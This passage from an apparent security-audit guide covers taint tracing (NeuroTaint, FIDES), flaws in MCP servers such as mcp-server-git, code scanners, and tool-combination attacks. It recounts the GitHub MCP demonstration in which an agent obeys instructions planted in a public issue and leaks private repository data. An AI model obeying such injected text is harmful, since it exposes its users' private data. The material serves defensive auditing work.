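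|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, shared wording or matching passage | Yes | 75 | 75 | 51 |
| Content reworded over several steps | Yes | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Content passed between sessions or agents | Yes | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Control influence | Yes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | Yes | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Source and sink on the same topic | No | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could have known already | No | 6 | 1 | 3 |
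| Other scenarios without a flow | No | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink merely shared a topic. This could be a serious problem in practice, because agents often read and write about one subject all day. For example, an agent might read a news article about interest rates and then send a client a report on rates based only on the bank's own data. TaintBench has few such cases, and half its scenarios contain a flow. If only one run in ten contained a flow, the same error rates would reduce NeuroTaint's precision to about 56%.

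NeuroTaint may have benefited from a higher threshold for what the paper calls "safe-control policies", where the similarity score had to reach 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these are the policies for scenarios without a flow, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely in the test. A deployer wouldn't know in advance where to apply it.

The comparison may also understate FIDES's performance. FIDES, the baseline, flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers connected it. A detector that flagged every scenario would have had an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark by other researchers, the two systems were almost equal (0.994 and 0.993 in the basic setting), and on a subset of another, ToolEmu, both scored 0.760. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, so they are a poor test of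 tracing. Still, NeuroTaint has a large lead only on the benchmark its developers built, although they did finalize the labels before comparing the detectors, and two of them reviewed every scenario template.

The labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, which makes recall harder to interpret for stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, but some of the flows counted as misses never happened because the model refused to make the call.

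Cai and colleagues leave out attacks through images and through text disguised with lookalike characters, so their figures don't apply to an agent that reads screenshots or scanned documents. NeuroTaint also doesn't judge whether a flow is harmful. When the researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review NeuroTaint's 203 alarms, it marked 179 of the 187 real flows as unsafe and none of the false alarms. But they had told it to treat any test marker that reached a sink as unsafe, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would judge ordinary business text.

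### How FIDES works

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, works out the label of anything derived from it, and checks the labels before a sensitive operation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which uses this method to check calls while the agent runs and can block them.

In FIDES, a label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that combines them.

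FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in its context. Before a tool call, it requires a trusted label for any action with serious consequences and lets data go only to recipients who are allowed to read it. The policy can differ for each parameter, so a message might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text.

These rules alone would make many agents useless, because one email from a stranger would make the context untrusted and block every important action that followed. FIDES therefore keeps such text away from the model that plans the work. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the steps are as follows:

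1. The planning model calls the tool that reads email. The program stores the messages in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The program stores the summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the sending tool, taking the recipient from the user's request and naming the summary variable as the text.

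The emails can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this design to Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which another system, CaMeL, also uses.

Some plans depend on what a message contains. For example, the planning model can ask the second model whether an email requests a meeting and restrict the answer to yes or no. A policy may accept that answer as safe enough to act on. The sender can still influence whether the agent creates a calendar entry, but can't pass an instruction through a yes-or-no answer.

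### What FIDES guarantees, and at what cost

If the labels are correct, no wording in an email can make FIDES allow a call that its policy forbids. NeuroTaint can't guarantee this because it estimates what happened in a finished run. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in simulated workplaces. Against a basic agent without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES's checks switched off, 21 still succeeded, so hiding text in variables didn't stop every injection. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three, all in its Slack environment, but the researchers excluded these after inspecting them and reported none.

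They excluded some cases because the attack altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. This leaves a gap for users because a hostile email can still make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, which FIDES will deliver to the right person unless the policy also requires trusted text.

The checks also prevent some legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed without any attack, using GPT-4o.

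| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the policy already allowed most of the necessary calls and the model struggled with the variables. The reasoning model o1 handled the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

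FIDES's guarantee depends on its labels. When testing it on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a deployer has no such list of attacks. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, although an MCP server's supplier writes them and can put instructions in them. An auditor therefore still has to check a FIDES deployment's labels against the inventory of channels.

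Its confidentiality guarantee covers only direct data flows. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the choice. If an agent contacts a particular clinic only after reading a certain diagnosis, the contact reveals the diagnosis even if the message is blank. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such flows because doing so would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

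Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

### Strict labels or semantic tracing

Supporters of strict labels can argue that an attacker chooses the wording, so a defence shouldn't depend on recognising it. Their rule also covers control influence better than TaintBench suggests. In the AutoGen example, the search result makes the context untrusted before the model chooses a tool, so FIDES should block the call to the outside server if the policy treats it as consequential. The rule also covers memory if the store keeps the labels with the data, as the formal model of FIDES requires, whereas the TaintBench baseline lost its labels when the session ended.

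Strict labels can flag harmless work. If an agent reads a newsletter and then files an unrelated expense claim, the claim still carries the newsletter's label. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens within single model calls. They took prompts from open-source programs in 2,103 groups of related repositories and had a model fill in plausible values. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so labelling everything was right for most inputs, at least in these short calls. In an agent, the errors can accumulate because one step's wrongly labelled output becomes the next step's input.

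Semantic tracing avoids many of these false alarms but misses some real flows. NeuroTaint mostly missed flows where text was reworded repeatedly, which an attacker could try to cause. Evidence for both approaches is also still limited. Wang and colleagues list the NeuroTaint and FIDES papers as not yet peer reviewed at the time of their survey.

As a compromise, Xu and colleagues propose Sightline, a tool that removes labels from inputs the output probably didn't use. It identifies them from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. With its threshold set to miss about 1% of real flows on average, Sightline removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. If a closed model hides its attention weights, Sightline can use those of an open model given the same text. In a test with an agent, it removed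 about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. But the 1% rate holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to write text that makes the calls differ.

Strict labelling is the better rule for an exposure audit, because the audit is meant to establish what a stranger's text could do. Wrongly keeping a path takes up some of the auditor's time, but wrongly dropping one can leave a hole that nobody checks again. The rule from the first section, "Once tainted, always untrusted", therefore still applies, and it also covers anything the model saves. Tracing is useful for deciding which paths to examine first and for investigating an incident. A flow found in the logs confirms a path on the map, but the path stays on the map even if tracing finds no flow.

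When the map has too many open paths, separating the contexts is safer than arguing that some of the text probably has no effect. Suppose the mailbox assistant from the first section can also save notes. A stranger's email can reach the recipient parameter when it arrives, and again in any later session that retrieves a note based on it. If a model without tools reads the mail and returns only a category from a fixed list, and the program saves only that category, the email's text no longer reaches a context where the model can send anything. The assistant could no longer reply to details in a message, so the deployer has to decide whether the task requires that.

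## Tool parameters: flaws in a Git server and what code scanners find

In the third part of the audit, the auditor identifies which tool parameters a stranger's text can set without any check in code. The auditor has already assumed that text in the context can influence every call the model makes, so this part covers the code between the call and the operation it triggers. Anthropic's mcp-server-git is a useful first case because it is a fairly simple program, belongs to a collection of reference implementations of MCP, and still had three serious flaws. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* recounts how researchers at the security firm Cyata found them by reading the source code.

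### Three flaws in mcp-server-git

Git records the history of a folder of files, known as a repository. The server offers Git's operations to a model as tools. For example, git_log returns the history, git_diff shows the differences between versions, and git_add marks files for the next saved version. The model uses the repo_path parameter to name the repository it wants to work on. A deployer can start the server with the --repository setting, which should limit it to a single repository.

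CVE-2025-68145 concerns that limit. The server opened whatever path each call gave in repo_path, without checking it against the setting. An agent meant for one project could therefore work on any repository the server's process could reach. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10.

CVE-2025-68143 is in git_init, the tool that creates a new repository. The other tools needed an existing repository, which kept them out of ordinary folders. But git_init accepted any folder, and once it had made that folder a repository, the other tools would work there too. In Cyata's example, the folder holds a user's login keys, which the agent could then read into its context. That step doesn't send the keys to anyone, but an image address in the agent's reply could, as in EchoLeak.

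CVE-2025-68144 is in git_diff, whose target parameter should name a version to compare with. The server passed this value straight to Git's command line, where Git treats a value that starts with a dash as an option. One of Git's options writes the output to a file, so an attacker could overwrite any file the server could write to. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same flaw in git_checkout.

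An outsider can exploit any of these flaws through text the model reads, such as a README file or a bug report. A developer who assumes the user is choosing the tool's parameters may see little reason to check them, because the user could run the same Git commands directly.

Adding a filesystem server made the Git server's flaws more dangerous. Git lets a repository's configuration name commands that Git runs when it handles certain files, so permission to write files in a repository can amount to permission to run programs. The Git server had no tool for writing that configuration, but Anthropic's filesystem server can write files, and so can the built-in editing tools of programming environments such as Cursor. Cyata showed that an attacker could combine the Git and filesystem servers so that a routine Git operation ran the attacker's code. The auditor therefore has to know what the other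 servers can do before deciding how much damage a parameter could cause, even when each tool works as intended.

Cyata first reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" a day later rather than accepted. A second report on 6 July added the git_diff flaw and the way to run code. Anthropic reopened the matter on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September, and the three CVE numbers followed on 17 December. For almost six months after the first report, a search of the CVE catalogue would have found none of these flaws, although anyone who read the handler could have seen that it ignored the --repository setting.

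Published sources also disagree about which version is safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* says the flaws affect releases before 8 December, and INCIBE gives version 2025.12.17 as the one with the git_diff fix. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*, which lists the server's known flaws together, gives 2025.12.18, as does Cyata. An auditor should actually look for a later version still, because another flaw turned up in 2026:

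| Flaw | Unchecked parameter | What it allowed | Fix | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | repo_path in git_init | Making any folder a repository | Removal of the tool | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | target in git_diff, and the equivalent in git_checkout | Overwriting files | Code rejects a leading dash and confirms that the value names a real version | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | repo_path in the other tools | Working on any repository | Code resolves both paths and confirms that the requested one is inside the permitted one | 2025.12.18 |
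| CVE-2026-27735 | files in git_add | Adding files from outside the repository | Server uses Git's own command, which rejects such paths | 2026.1.14 |

The 2026 flaw was in a parameter that the earlier fixes hadn't covered. By then the server checked which repository a call could use, but not which files git_add could add to it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), the server relied on a library function that didn't enforce the repository's boundaries, so private files could be committed and leave the machine when someone pushed the commit.

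VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes the same dash problem in git-mcp-server, a different Git server, where three tools passed unchecked values to Git. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) dates the entry for this flaw to 4 September 2026, almost nine months after the fix to Anthropic's server. When an auditor reads about a flaw in one server, it's worth checking for it in any other server that wraps the same program.

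### The parameter check

Someone who followed a single value through the code could have found each of these flaws. The value starts in the tool's handler, the function that receives the call, and ends at the operation that uses it. An auditor can carry out the same check on any server whose code is available:

1. List the tools that the server registers, using the code or the list that the running server returns. A README may be out of date.
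2. Find the handler for each tool and write down its parameters.
3. Follow each parameter through every function that receives it, until it reaches an operation such as opening a file or running a program. Note any code along the way that can reject or change the value.
4. Ask the question in the table below that belongs to that operation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for anything the handler itself fetches from outside.

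| Operation | Question | A sufficient check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing a file | Does the code confine the path? | It resolves the path, including any links, and confirms that the result is inside a permitted folder |
| Running a program | Does the code separate the value from the command and its options? | It passes the value without a shell, rejects a leading dash, and confirms that the value names something that exists |
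| Making a web request or sending a message | Does the code restrict the address? | It compares the host or recipient with a list of permitted ones |
| Querying a database | Does the code fix the query? | It sends a prepared query and passes the values separately |

A path can begin with the permitted folder's name and still lead outside it, either through `..`, which moves up one folder, or through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. The fix for CVE-2025-68145 therefore resolves both the requested path and the permitted folder's path to their real locations before comparing them.

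Running a program with a value from a tool parameter creates two dangers. If the server builds a line of text and gives it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, characters in the value can end the intended command and begin another. Passing the value directly to the program avoids the shell, but the program may still treat the value as an option, as happened in git_diff. Checking only that no shell is involved would miss this second danger.

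Addresses are the hardest parameters to restrict, because a tool for reading web pages can't work from a short list of sites. Developers often block private addresses instead. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case in markdownify-mcp, a server that converts web pages to plain text. Its developers responded to a flaw in the address parameter by allowing only web addresses outside the private ranges. A user then pointed out that the new check was minimal and shared the weaknesses of the project it came from. For tools like this, it's safer to run the server on a machine whose network settings block access to internal systems, because that limit doesn't depend on recognising every bad address.

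The fifth step covers a flaw that the parameters alone wouldn't reveal. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes search-solodit-mcp, a server that retrieves security reports from the website Solodit. Its handler downloads a report and passes part of the response to eval, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. The model supplies only a short name for the report, and the dangerous text comes from the website, so anyone who can influence that response may be able to run code on the user's machine.

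The answers go into the "check in code" column of the audit's table. If a supplier hosts the server and doesn't publish its code, the auditor should write "unknown" and leave the path marked as open. Asking the supplier is still useful, especially if the question is specific, such as "do you resolve symbolic links before checking the path?"

### Why the schema isn't enough

Many servers check each call against the tool's schema, but a harmful value can pass this check. The weather tool's schema in the first section accepted any string, and any path an attacker might want in repo_path is also well formed.

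Hou and colleagues give an example in mcp-server-text-editor, a server for viewing and editing files. Its schema limits the command parameter to five values, such as "view" and "create", but accepts any text for the path. The code checks that the path is absolute, meaning it starts at the top of the file system. If the path is a folder and the command is "view", the server inserts the path into a shell command. An absolute path can still contain characters that the shell treats specially, so this check doesn't prevent an attacker from running commands.

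That tool's two parameters need different audit entries. The command parameter accepts only five commands, so as long as the server enforces the schema, a hostile email can at most make the model choose a different one. That may still cause harm, since one of them creates files, but the auditor can examine all five. The path parameter has a type but no effective limit, so its entry should read "none".

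### The two directions of flow in a server

Reading every handler takes time, and a deployment may have dozens of tools. Hou and colleagues published a program in May 2026, MCP-BiFlow, that looks for unchecked values automatically by searching for flows in two directions.

In request-side propagation, a value from the tool call reaches a sensitive operation, as `target` did in `git_diff`. In return-side propagation, outside content or private data reaches the result the server returns to the model. Most code scanners look only for request-side propagation because most programs are meant to return data to the caller, but with an agent, that data enters the model's context.

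Hou and colleagues trace both directions through fetch-mcp, a server that downloads web pages. Its fetch_html tool has a url parameter. On the request side, the path looks like this:

1. The model's call arrives, and the handler reads its arguments.
2. The schema confirms that url is a well-formed web address.
3. The handler passes the address to a function called html, which passes it to another called _fetch.
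4. That function refuses addresses it recognises as private and requests the page from any other.

The danger here is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server request an address the attacker can't reach directly, such as an administration page on a company's internal network. MCP-BiFlow keeps the taint on the address after the schema check because the attacker can still supply any well-formed address. It weighs the test for private addresses as evidence but doesn't automatically remove the taint.

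On the return side, the server receives the page's text, shortens it to a maximum length, and puts it in the tool's result. Shortening the text doesn't make it safer, so the result still carries the label for outside content. MCP-BiFlow finds this flow by tracing back from the result to the download.

The directions can combine. For example, a page that the model reads through fetch_html may cause it to request a second address, this one inside the company. Hou and colleagues call these cases mixed chains and cite a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes (CVE-2025-53355) in which text from a system log could influence a later tool call. Because part of a mixed chain runs through the model, the auditor has to assume that the connection exists.

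The two kinds of finding belong in different parts of an audit. A request-side flow without a proper check is a defect that the server's developer can fix. A return-side flow is often the tool's whole purpose, as when fetch-mcp returns a web page. The auditor should check that the flow is listed in the inventory of input channels. It needs no further investigation unless the server returns something it has no reason to reveal, such as its own passwords.

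### How MCP-BiFlow works, and its test on 32 known flaws

MCP-BiFlow analyses a server without running it. It finds the function that handles each tool and marks the sources and sinks in that code. It then traces data forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and keeps a path only if the two searches meet. Finally, it discards paths with an effective check, such as a list of permitted values or a prepared database query. It uses fixed rules for most of this and a language model for unclear cases.

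Hou and colleagues collected 32 confirmed flaws from public advisories and security reports and ran MCP-BiFlow and four existing scanners on them. Nineteen of the flaws let an attacker run commands or code, ten gave access to files, two allowed SSRF and one affected a database.

| Scanner | Flaws found | Why it missed others |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1 | Its default rules don't treat the parameters of MCP tools as a source |
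| Semgrep | 8 | It recognises misuse of a function on the spot, but loses values that pass through helper functions |
| Snyk Code | 10 | It knows the common ways to declare an MCP tool, but not less direct ones |
| MCPScan | 11 | It has rules for MCP, but doesn't trace complete paths in both directions |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 | It can't follow some JavaScript constructions |

Much of the difficulty is finding the handlers. A scanner for ordinary web applications starts from the ways popular frameworks connect an address to a function. MCP servers vary much more in how they connect a tool to its function. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python servers and found that 54 declared each tool directly above its function, which is easy to recognise. Another 13 used a general handler that receives all calls and sorts them by tool name, and 32 used something else or a mixture. Among 100 JavaScript and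 TypeScript servers, 44 used a general handler. If a scanner can't tell that a function handles a tool call, it has no basis for treating the function's parameters as untrusted.

This set includes all four of the mcp-server-git flaws. MCP-BiFlow found them all, and the other four scanners found none. Hou and colleagues class these flaws as outside what MCPScan can detect, so its result on them isn't exactly a failure. At least six of the 32 flaws fall outside its scope, so its score on the flaws it was built for is better than 11 out of 32 suggests. But a team that ran any of those four scanners on Anthropic's server would have received no warning about these flaws, while Cyata found the first problem just by reading the handler.

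The test measures only recall, because every item in the set is a real flaw. A scanner that flagged every line of code would have found all 32. The test also barely covers the return side, since 24 of the flaws are on the request side alone and the other eight are mixed chains. CodeQL's poor result applies to its default rules. It can trace data across functions, so a team that wrote its own rules for MCP might get much better results.

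It's also unclear which two flaws MCP-BiFlow missed. The text of *Unsafe by Flow* names CVE-2025-61685 and CVE-2025-65513, and explains that MCP-BiFlow loses track of the data in both. The results table instead marks CVE-2025-65513 as found and CVE-2026-2178 as missed. The total is 30 either way, but the discrepancy matters because CVE-2025-65513 is the flaw in fetch-mcp, the paper's worked example. The trace above correctly shows how data moves through fetch-mcp's code, but MCP-BiFlow may not be able to produce it by itself.

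### Scans of public servers

Hou and colleagues then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 public repositories of MCP servers. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 possible flaws in 424 servers. Two rounds of manual review confirmed 118 of them, in 87 servers. Of these, 111 let an attacker run code, five affected database queries and two allowed SSRF. In 97 cases, the dangerous operation was a call to exec, execSync or execAsync, which JavaScript programs use to run shell commands. An auditor with limited time to review an unfamiliar JavaScript server could start by searching for those three names.

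Reviewers rejected about four in five of the possible flaws, including 216 in the first round. Their reasons show what a person has to check after a scan. In 122 cases, the caller didn't really control where the request went, and in another 53, the destination was fixed or came from the configuration. In 21, a check in the code already made the shell command safe. The final round applied stricter standards because the researchers meant to report the results to developers, so some of the rejected cases were doubtful rather than plainly wrong.

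The 87 servers are less than 1% of those scanned, but that isn't an estimate of how common such flaws are, because the researchers reviewed only the highest-risk output and MCP-BiFlow misses some flaws. None of the 118 confirmed paths is a file-access flaw like the ones in mcp-server-git, although that type makes up almost a third of the 32 known flaws. The more than 15,000 servers scanned probably include some with flaws of that type.

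In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether a model could be led to trigger each flaw. Their program, VIPER-MCP, begins much as MCP-BiFlow does, by tracing parameters to dangerous operations and identifying the tool involved. It then runs the server with monitoring on those operations, connects an agent, and has a language model write requests for the agent. If a request leads the agent to the wrong tool, or a check stops the value before it reaches the operation, VIPER-MCP revises the request and tries again. It reports a flaw only when the monitoring shows that the value reached the operation.

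VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws across 39,884 repositories, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. One flaw was in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer. Bytebot's file-writing tool put the destination path into a shell command that ran with full administrator rights inside the agent's isolated container. Nothing in the tool's description suggested that it used a shell.

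Sun and colleagues report no false alarms for VIPER-MCP, compared with false positive rates of 24.6% and 43.1% for two earlier MCP scanners. Its false negative rate was 7.7%, and theirs were 63.8% and 73.1%. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms largely because it reports only flaws it has triggered, which helps developers who have a long list of warnings. An auditor can use its reports to decide which flaws to fix first, but a path that it failed to trigger is still an exposure and stays in the table.

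VIPER-MCP also leaves out tools that are meant to do dangerous things. For example, Sun and colleagues don't count a tool built to run shell commands as flawed when it runs one. That is sensible when searching for programming errors. In an exposure audit, however, the same tool is one of the most serious entries in the table, because a stranger's text can set its parameter without any check. A server can therefore pass such a scan and still be unsafe to connect to an agent that reads email.

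Agent Audit covers more kinds of problem than MCP-BiFlow, but in less depth. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested it on 22 samples of code and configuration in which they had marked 42 flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, all from its rules for MCP settings, while Semgrep found 10 and raised none. These results can't be compared directly with MCP-BiFlow's, because only 19 of the 42 flaws involve injection or running code. Many of the others are of kinds MCP-BiFlow doesn't look for, namely exposed passwords and risky MCP settings, such as access to too much of the file system.

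Agent Audit is fast enough to run on every code change, taking less than a second for 22,000 lines. It is this fast because it traces data only within a single function, so it can't follow the address in fetch-mcp, which passes through three functions before the request. Agent Audit also works mainly on Python. It only searches JavaScript and TypeScript for suspicious patterns, but 23 of the 32 flaws that Hou and colleagues collected are in servers written in those two languages. Finally, it gives a warning lower confidence when the code checks the value's type. A type check often leaves the danger in place, so auditors should read the low-confidence warnings as well.

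For a deployment with a handful of servers, scanning first and then reading the handlers is probably the best use of time. Agent Audit can check the passwords and settings, and MCP-BiFlow can produce a list of places to look. Neither result is enough to fill in the "check in code" column, because a scanner that reports nothing about a parameter may have found a proper check or may not have recognised the handler.

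### Safety limits in tool descriptions

Fixing a server takes time, and the deployer often can't do it. Shi and colleagues collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. The flaws that developers fixed took them an average of 37 days, and those still open had been public for an average of 92 days. The average fix changed 204 lines of code in three or four files, and four of the 41 fixes the researchers examined left the flaw exploitable.

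SpellSmith, a system proposed in July 2026, aims to reduce the danger without changing the server's code. In the same study, only 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions from 100 servers contained any security guidance. SpellSmith uses a tool's description and parameters to guess what could go wrong, then adds a warning to the description. The warning states which parameters may carry hostile values and which requests the model should refuse. SpellSmith also adds a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders the call before the program makes it.

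Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 792 prompts written to exploit the known flaws. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

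Warnings alone, just a few sentences of text, reduced the attack success rate from 57% to about 7%, but 72 of the 792 prompts still succeeded at least once. Reflection alone did better than any warning, and with both in place, only one prompt ever succeeded.

Much of the effect seems to come from making the model more cautious overall, since a warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right flaw, and far better than a general warning. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests. Shi and colleagues report results only for attacks, so a model that refused every call would get a perfect score. A deployer should first try the method on a few weeks of ordinary tasks.

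The attacks were also in the user's own message. An agent that reads email encounters injected instructions in a tool's result, often in the middle of a long task, and the model may treat those differently. The results for one older model and one kind of attack don't establish how well the warnings would work for such an agent.

Even if the method worked equally well for every model, none of the parameters would be validated. With such a warning in mcp-server-git, git_diff would still have passed its target to Git unchanged whenever the model got it wrong. The entry in the "check in code" column therefore remains "none", with a note that a warning is in place. A deployer waiting for a fix loses little by adding the warning, but switching off the affected tool is more reliable. Anthropic removed git_init from its server in September 2025 because the server was meant to work on existing repositories,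 according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025).

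## Tool combinations: a census of 1,360 servers

A deployment can validate every tool parameter and still be open to attack, because an attacker can combine tools that each work as intended. To steal data through an injection, attackers need an agent that can read text they wrote, read private data, and send that data somewhere they can see it. One tool may provide all three abilities, or three tools from different suppliers may provide one each. After checking the parameters, the auditor has to look at all the tools together.

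### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, publishes an MCP server that lets an agent work with a user's repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through this server that the security company demonstrated on an account of its own. The account had one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The attack went like this:

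1. The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman repository that contained instructions for an agent.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent called the GitHub server, which returned the issues, including the hostile one.
4. The agent followed the instructions and read the user's private repositories through the same server.
5. It put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

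The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The parameter check from the previous section would have found nothing wrong, because the repositories in the agent's calls all existed and the user's account had access to them. The user had asked about the issues in only one repository. But the server works through the user's account, so the agent could reach the private repositories as well, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorised.

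Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve this problem by patching the server. It recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, and offers a rule for its Guardrails product that allows only one repository per session. Unlike the checks in the previous section, this rule compares the parameters of one call with those of an earlier call. It would have stopped the agent at step 4. However, the rule depends on a list of tools and on the repository named in each call, so it can't check a tool that searches all of a user's repositories without naming one. A credential that reaches only the public repository is a simpler limit, though the user would need a separate credential for private work.

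### Three abilities on 1,360 servers

In the GitHub demonstration, one server had all three abilities. A census of public MCP servers suggests that this is unusual. The census started with 12,700 servers from two directories and a list on GitHub, and kept the 2,191 that anyone could install and run without further setup. Connections succeeded with 1,360 of these, which offered 12,230 tools.

Language models labelled each server's tools from the complete list, including descriptions and input schemas. They judged whether each tool could fetch text from outside sources that an attacker might control, read sensitive local or personal data, or send arbitrary text to an outside address. In the original version of the census, three models from different companies judged every tool, and a tool received a label only if all three agreed. The models couldn't detect an ability that a tool's description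 left out.

The researchers have since revised their counts. The revised census found about 1,060 usable tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers:

| Ability | Servers with this ability | Servers with only this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | 128 | 121 |
| Reading private data | 155 | 149 |
| Sending data out | 96 | 89 |

The last column adds up to 359. Another seven servers had two abilities and two had all three, which makes 368. The remaining two servers are unexplained, but they are too few to affect the result.

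Only two of the 1,360 servers could therefore complete the theft by themselves. Most servers had none of the three abilities, and 359 had exactly one, which usually matched the server's job. Servers for finding information mostly brought in outside text, development servers often read configuration files and logs that could contain passwords, and mail and messaging servers sent text out.

An auditor who checked servers one at a time would pass nearly all of them, and might still approve an exposed deployment. If someone installs ten servers picked at random from the revised census, the chance that any one of them has all three abilities is about 1.5%, but the chance that the ten have all three between them is about 21%. Real users don't pick at random, and someone who wants an agent to research a subject, consult company files and email the result will deliberately install servers that provide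 all three.

The researchers also tested whether tools from different servers would work together in an attack. They built ten chains, each with one tool for reading outside content, one for reading private data and one for sending data out. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used a single mail server. They set up the agent in Cursor to run tools automatically. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten tries, and three of those leaked it in six to eight tries.

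The chain that never worked started with a web page, read the user's work plans and ended with a music collection. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to lead through tools with unrelated purposes. The chain still belongs in the audit's table, because another attacker might find wording that connects the tools.

### Noma Security's higher figure

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports on a 2026 study by Noma Security, the company that found ForcedLeak. Half of the servers in the study that could communicate externally also had access to untrusted input and sensitive data. An auditor comparing this result with the census has to use the same denominator, the servers that can send data out. The share in the revised census was much lower, at two of 96 servers, or 2%.

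Part of the difference comes from the samples. Noma studied hundreds of popular servers and skills, including those that organisations had deployed. The census covered servers that the researchers could run without much setup. They report that about 30% of servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, for example because the service required a company login. The census therefore probably underrepresents servers that connect agents to company systems, which are the most likely to hold private data.

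Definitions matter at least as much. In the original census, 93 of the 363 servers that could send data out (26%) had all three abilities, compared with 2% after the revision. Both versions covered 1,360 servers and 12,230 tools, so most of the change must come from the labels. Discogs, a music catalogue server, had all three abilities in the original count and two in the revised one.

Some of the labels also seem too narrow for an audit. A mailbox contains both strangers' text and private data, so any server that can read and send mail has all three abilities. The census included 54 servers for email and other communication. Some may only send, but a total of two servers with all three abilities still looks low. Similarly, a tool that can download a web page from any address can send private data out in the address itself, as happened with image addresses in EchoLeak. The original census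 labelled 2,652 tools as able to read outside content, but only 47 of those as also able to send data out.

Tools that run commands are the simplest case, since one command can download a page, another can read a file and a third can send the file somewhere. All 16 tools that the original census found to have all three abilities were of this type. Noma found that one in four popular servers allowed arbitrary code execution, according to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026). If Noma counted each of those servers as having all three abilities, that would explain much of its higher figure.

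Noma sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure, but its sample is closer to what a company's auditor will encounter. Since the share can move from 26% to 2% when the labels change, an auditor can't use either study to decide whether a particular server is safe to add. The auditor has to label the deployment's own tools, which doesn't take long for a handful of servers.

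### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

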